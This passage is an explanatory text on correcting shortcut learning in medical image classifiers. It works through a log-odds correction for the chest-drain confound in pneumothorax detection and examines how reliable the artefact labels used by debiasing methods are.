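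corrected log-odds = original log-odds − log-odds of the group's rate + log-odds of the common rate

The log-odds of 75% are ln 3, or about 1.1. Those of 25% are about −1.1, and those of 50% are 0. With a common rate of 50%, the correction therefore lowers the log-odds by 1.1 for patients with a drain, which divides their odds by 3, and raises them by 1.1 for patients without one, which multiplies their odds by 3.

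| Patient | Network's output | Corrected output |
|---|---|---|
| Drain, lung gives no clear evidence | 75% | 50% |
| No drain, lung gives no clear evidence | 25% | 50% |
| Drain, lung looks fairly healthy | 60% | 33% |
| No drain, lung looks fairly abnormal | 40% | 67% |

Before the correction, the third patient ranks above the fourth because of the drain. Afterwards the order reverses. The correction does not change the ranking among patients with a drain or among those without one, so it cannot make the network any better at detecting disease from the lungs.

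A real network's outputs may be too extreme for a fixed shift to correct, so Kina and Petersen fitted a separate correction curve for each group on validation images, weighting the images so that both diagnoses counted equally. In the CheXpert experiment described earlier, this raised the AUROC from 0.23 to 0.73 on X-rays where drain and disease disagreed. Where they agreed, it fell from 0.995 to 0.73, because the drain no longer helped. The network had evidently learned signs of the disease itself, but its final classification step had given more weight to the drain.

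Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only that final step on a small balanced set, gave 0.45 where drain and disease disagreed and 0.81 where they agreed. An adversarial method gave 0.68 and 0.69 respectively, not clearly worse than the correction. The test had only 100 images, 25 from each group, so each figure could be off by more than 0.1.

Because the correction needs no access to the network's features, it also works with foundation models that developers can't retrain. With one such model, MedSigLIP, it raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.87 on images with either a drain or the disease but not both, and lowered it from 0.89 to 0.76 on images with both or neither. The AUROC may have ended up higher in the first group because the method overcorrected, or because untreated collapses are easier to see than treated ones.

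The method assumes that someone knows whether each new patient has a drain. It also needs validation images from all four groups. If every patient with a drain had a pneumothorax, the log-odds of disease in that group would be infinite and no shift could correct it. The simple formula also assumes that a drain changes only how common the disease is, not how a collapsed lung looks.

Drains suit this approach because they are either present or absent, and staff or a second network can record them. The correction also suits a tool meant to find untreated patients, since it stops the tool from ranking them lower for having no drain. But the corrected output is no longer the probability of disease in that hospital, so it is less suitable for searching an archive.

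### How reliable are the artefact labels?

Most of the methods in this section depend on someone knowing which images have the artefact:

| Method | Where developers need artefact labels |
|---|---|
| Resampling, GroupDRO | Every training image |
| Adversarial unlearning, disentanglement | Every training image |
| Just Train Twice | A small validation set |
| MixUp, CutOut, CutMix | Nowhere |
| Teacher method | Only to choose the teacher's clean images |
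| Deep feature reweighting | A small balanced set |
| Correcting the output | Validation images and every new patient |

Labelling errors matter most in the rare groups. Suppose a program labels rulers in the invented clinic and is right for 95% of images with a ruler and 95% of those without. Of the 500 moles, it would correctly label about 48 of the 50 with a ruler, but it would also label about 22 of the 450 without one as having one. Nearly a third of the images in the "moles with a ruler" group would then have no ruler. GroupDRO would concentrate on this group, and resampling would repeat its errors many times.

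Correcting the output is also sensitive to labelling mistakes. If a patient has a drain but is labelled as not having one, the correction multiplies the odds by 3 when it should divide them by 3, so an output of 75% becomes 90% instead of 50%.

Automatic drain labels are doubtful for X-rays without a pneumothorax, where these methods need them. The NEATX collection has hand-made drain labels for 3,709 NIH-CXR14 X-rays, but all of these show a pneumothorax. For the X-rays without one, Pedersen and colleagues used labels from a network that other researchers had trained on NEATX. They inspected five images and found that in three the network had missed small drains near the top corner, though five images are too few to estimate an error rate. The network may also label drains that aren't there. It labelled 46% of the test X-rays without a pneumothorax as having a drain, compared with 13% of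 such X-rays in Rudolph and colleagues' hand-labelled collection, although the patients there may have differed.

*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes another drain detector trained on NEATX. It found every drain in the NEATX test images and classified 97.1% of the images correctly. Its developers then used it to label NIH-CXR14 and several outside collections without checking the results by hand, and they acknowledge that some labels may be wrong. If all the NEATX images show a pneumothorax, the test results are weak evidence of how well the detector works on patients without one.

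Kina and Petersen trained their own drain detector for CheXpert, which had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images. To limit errors, they kept only the X-rays it classified with the highest confidence. This probably made the drains in their experiment more conspicuous than usual. A hospital could not exclude patients whose X-rays were classified with low confidence.

Grouping images by a network's heatmaps could replace hand labelling. Delzer and Bender tested this with SpRAy, the method described in the previous section, and found that it performed poorly when the features were complex or the rare groups were very small.

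Labelling visible artefacts by hand may be practical. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei labelled all the rulers in their images manually and found ink with a colour filter, whose results they checked by eye. They note that untrained people can often spot such artefacts quickly. Nobody can label a scanner's noise by looking at an X-ray, so for diffuse artefacts developers depend on hospitals to record which device took each image.
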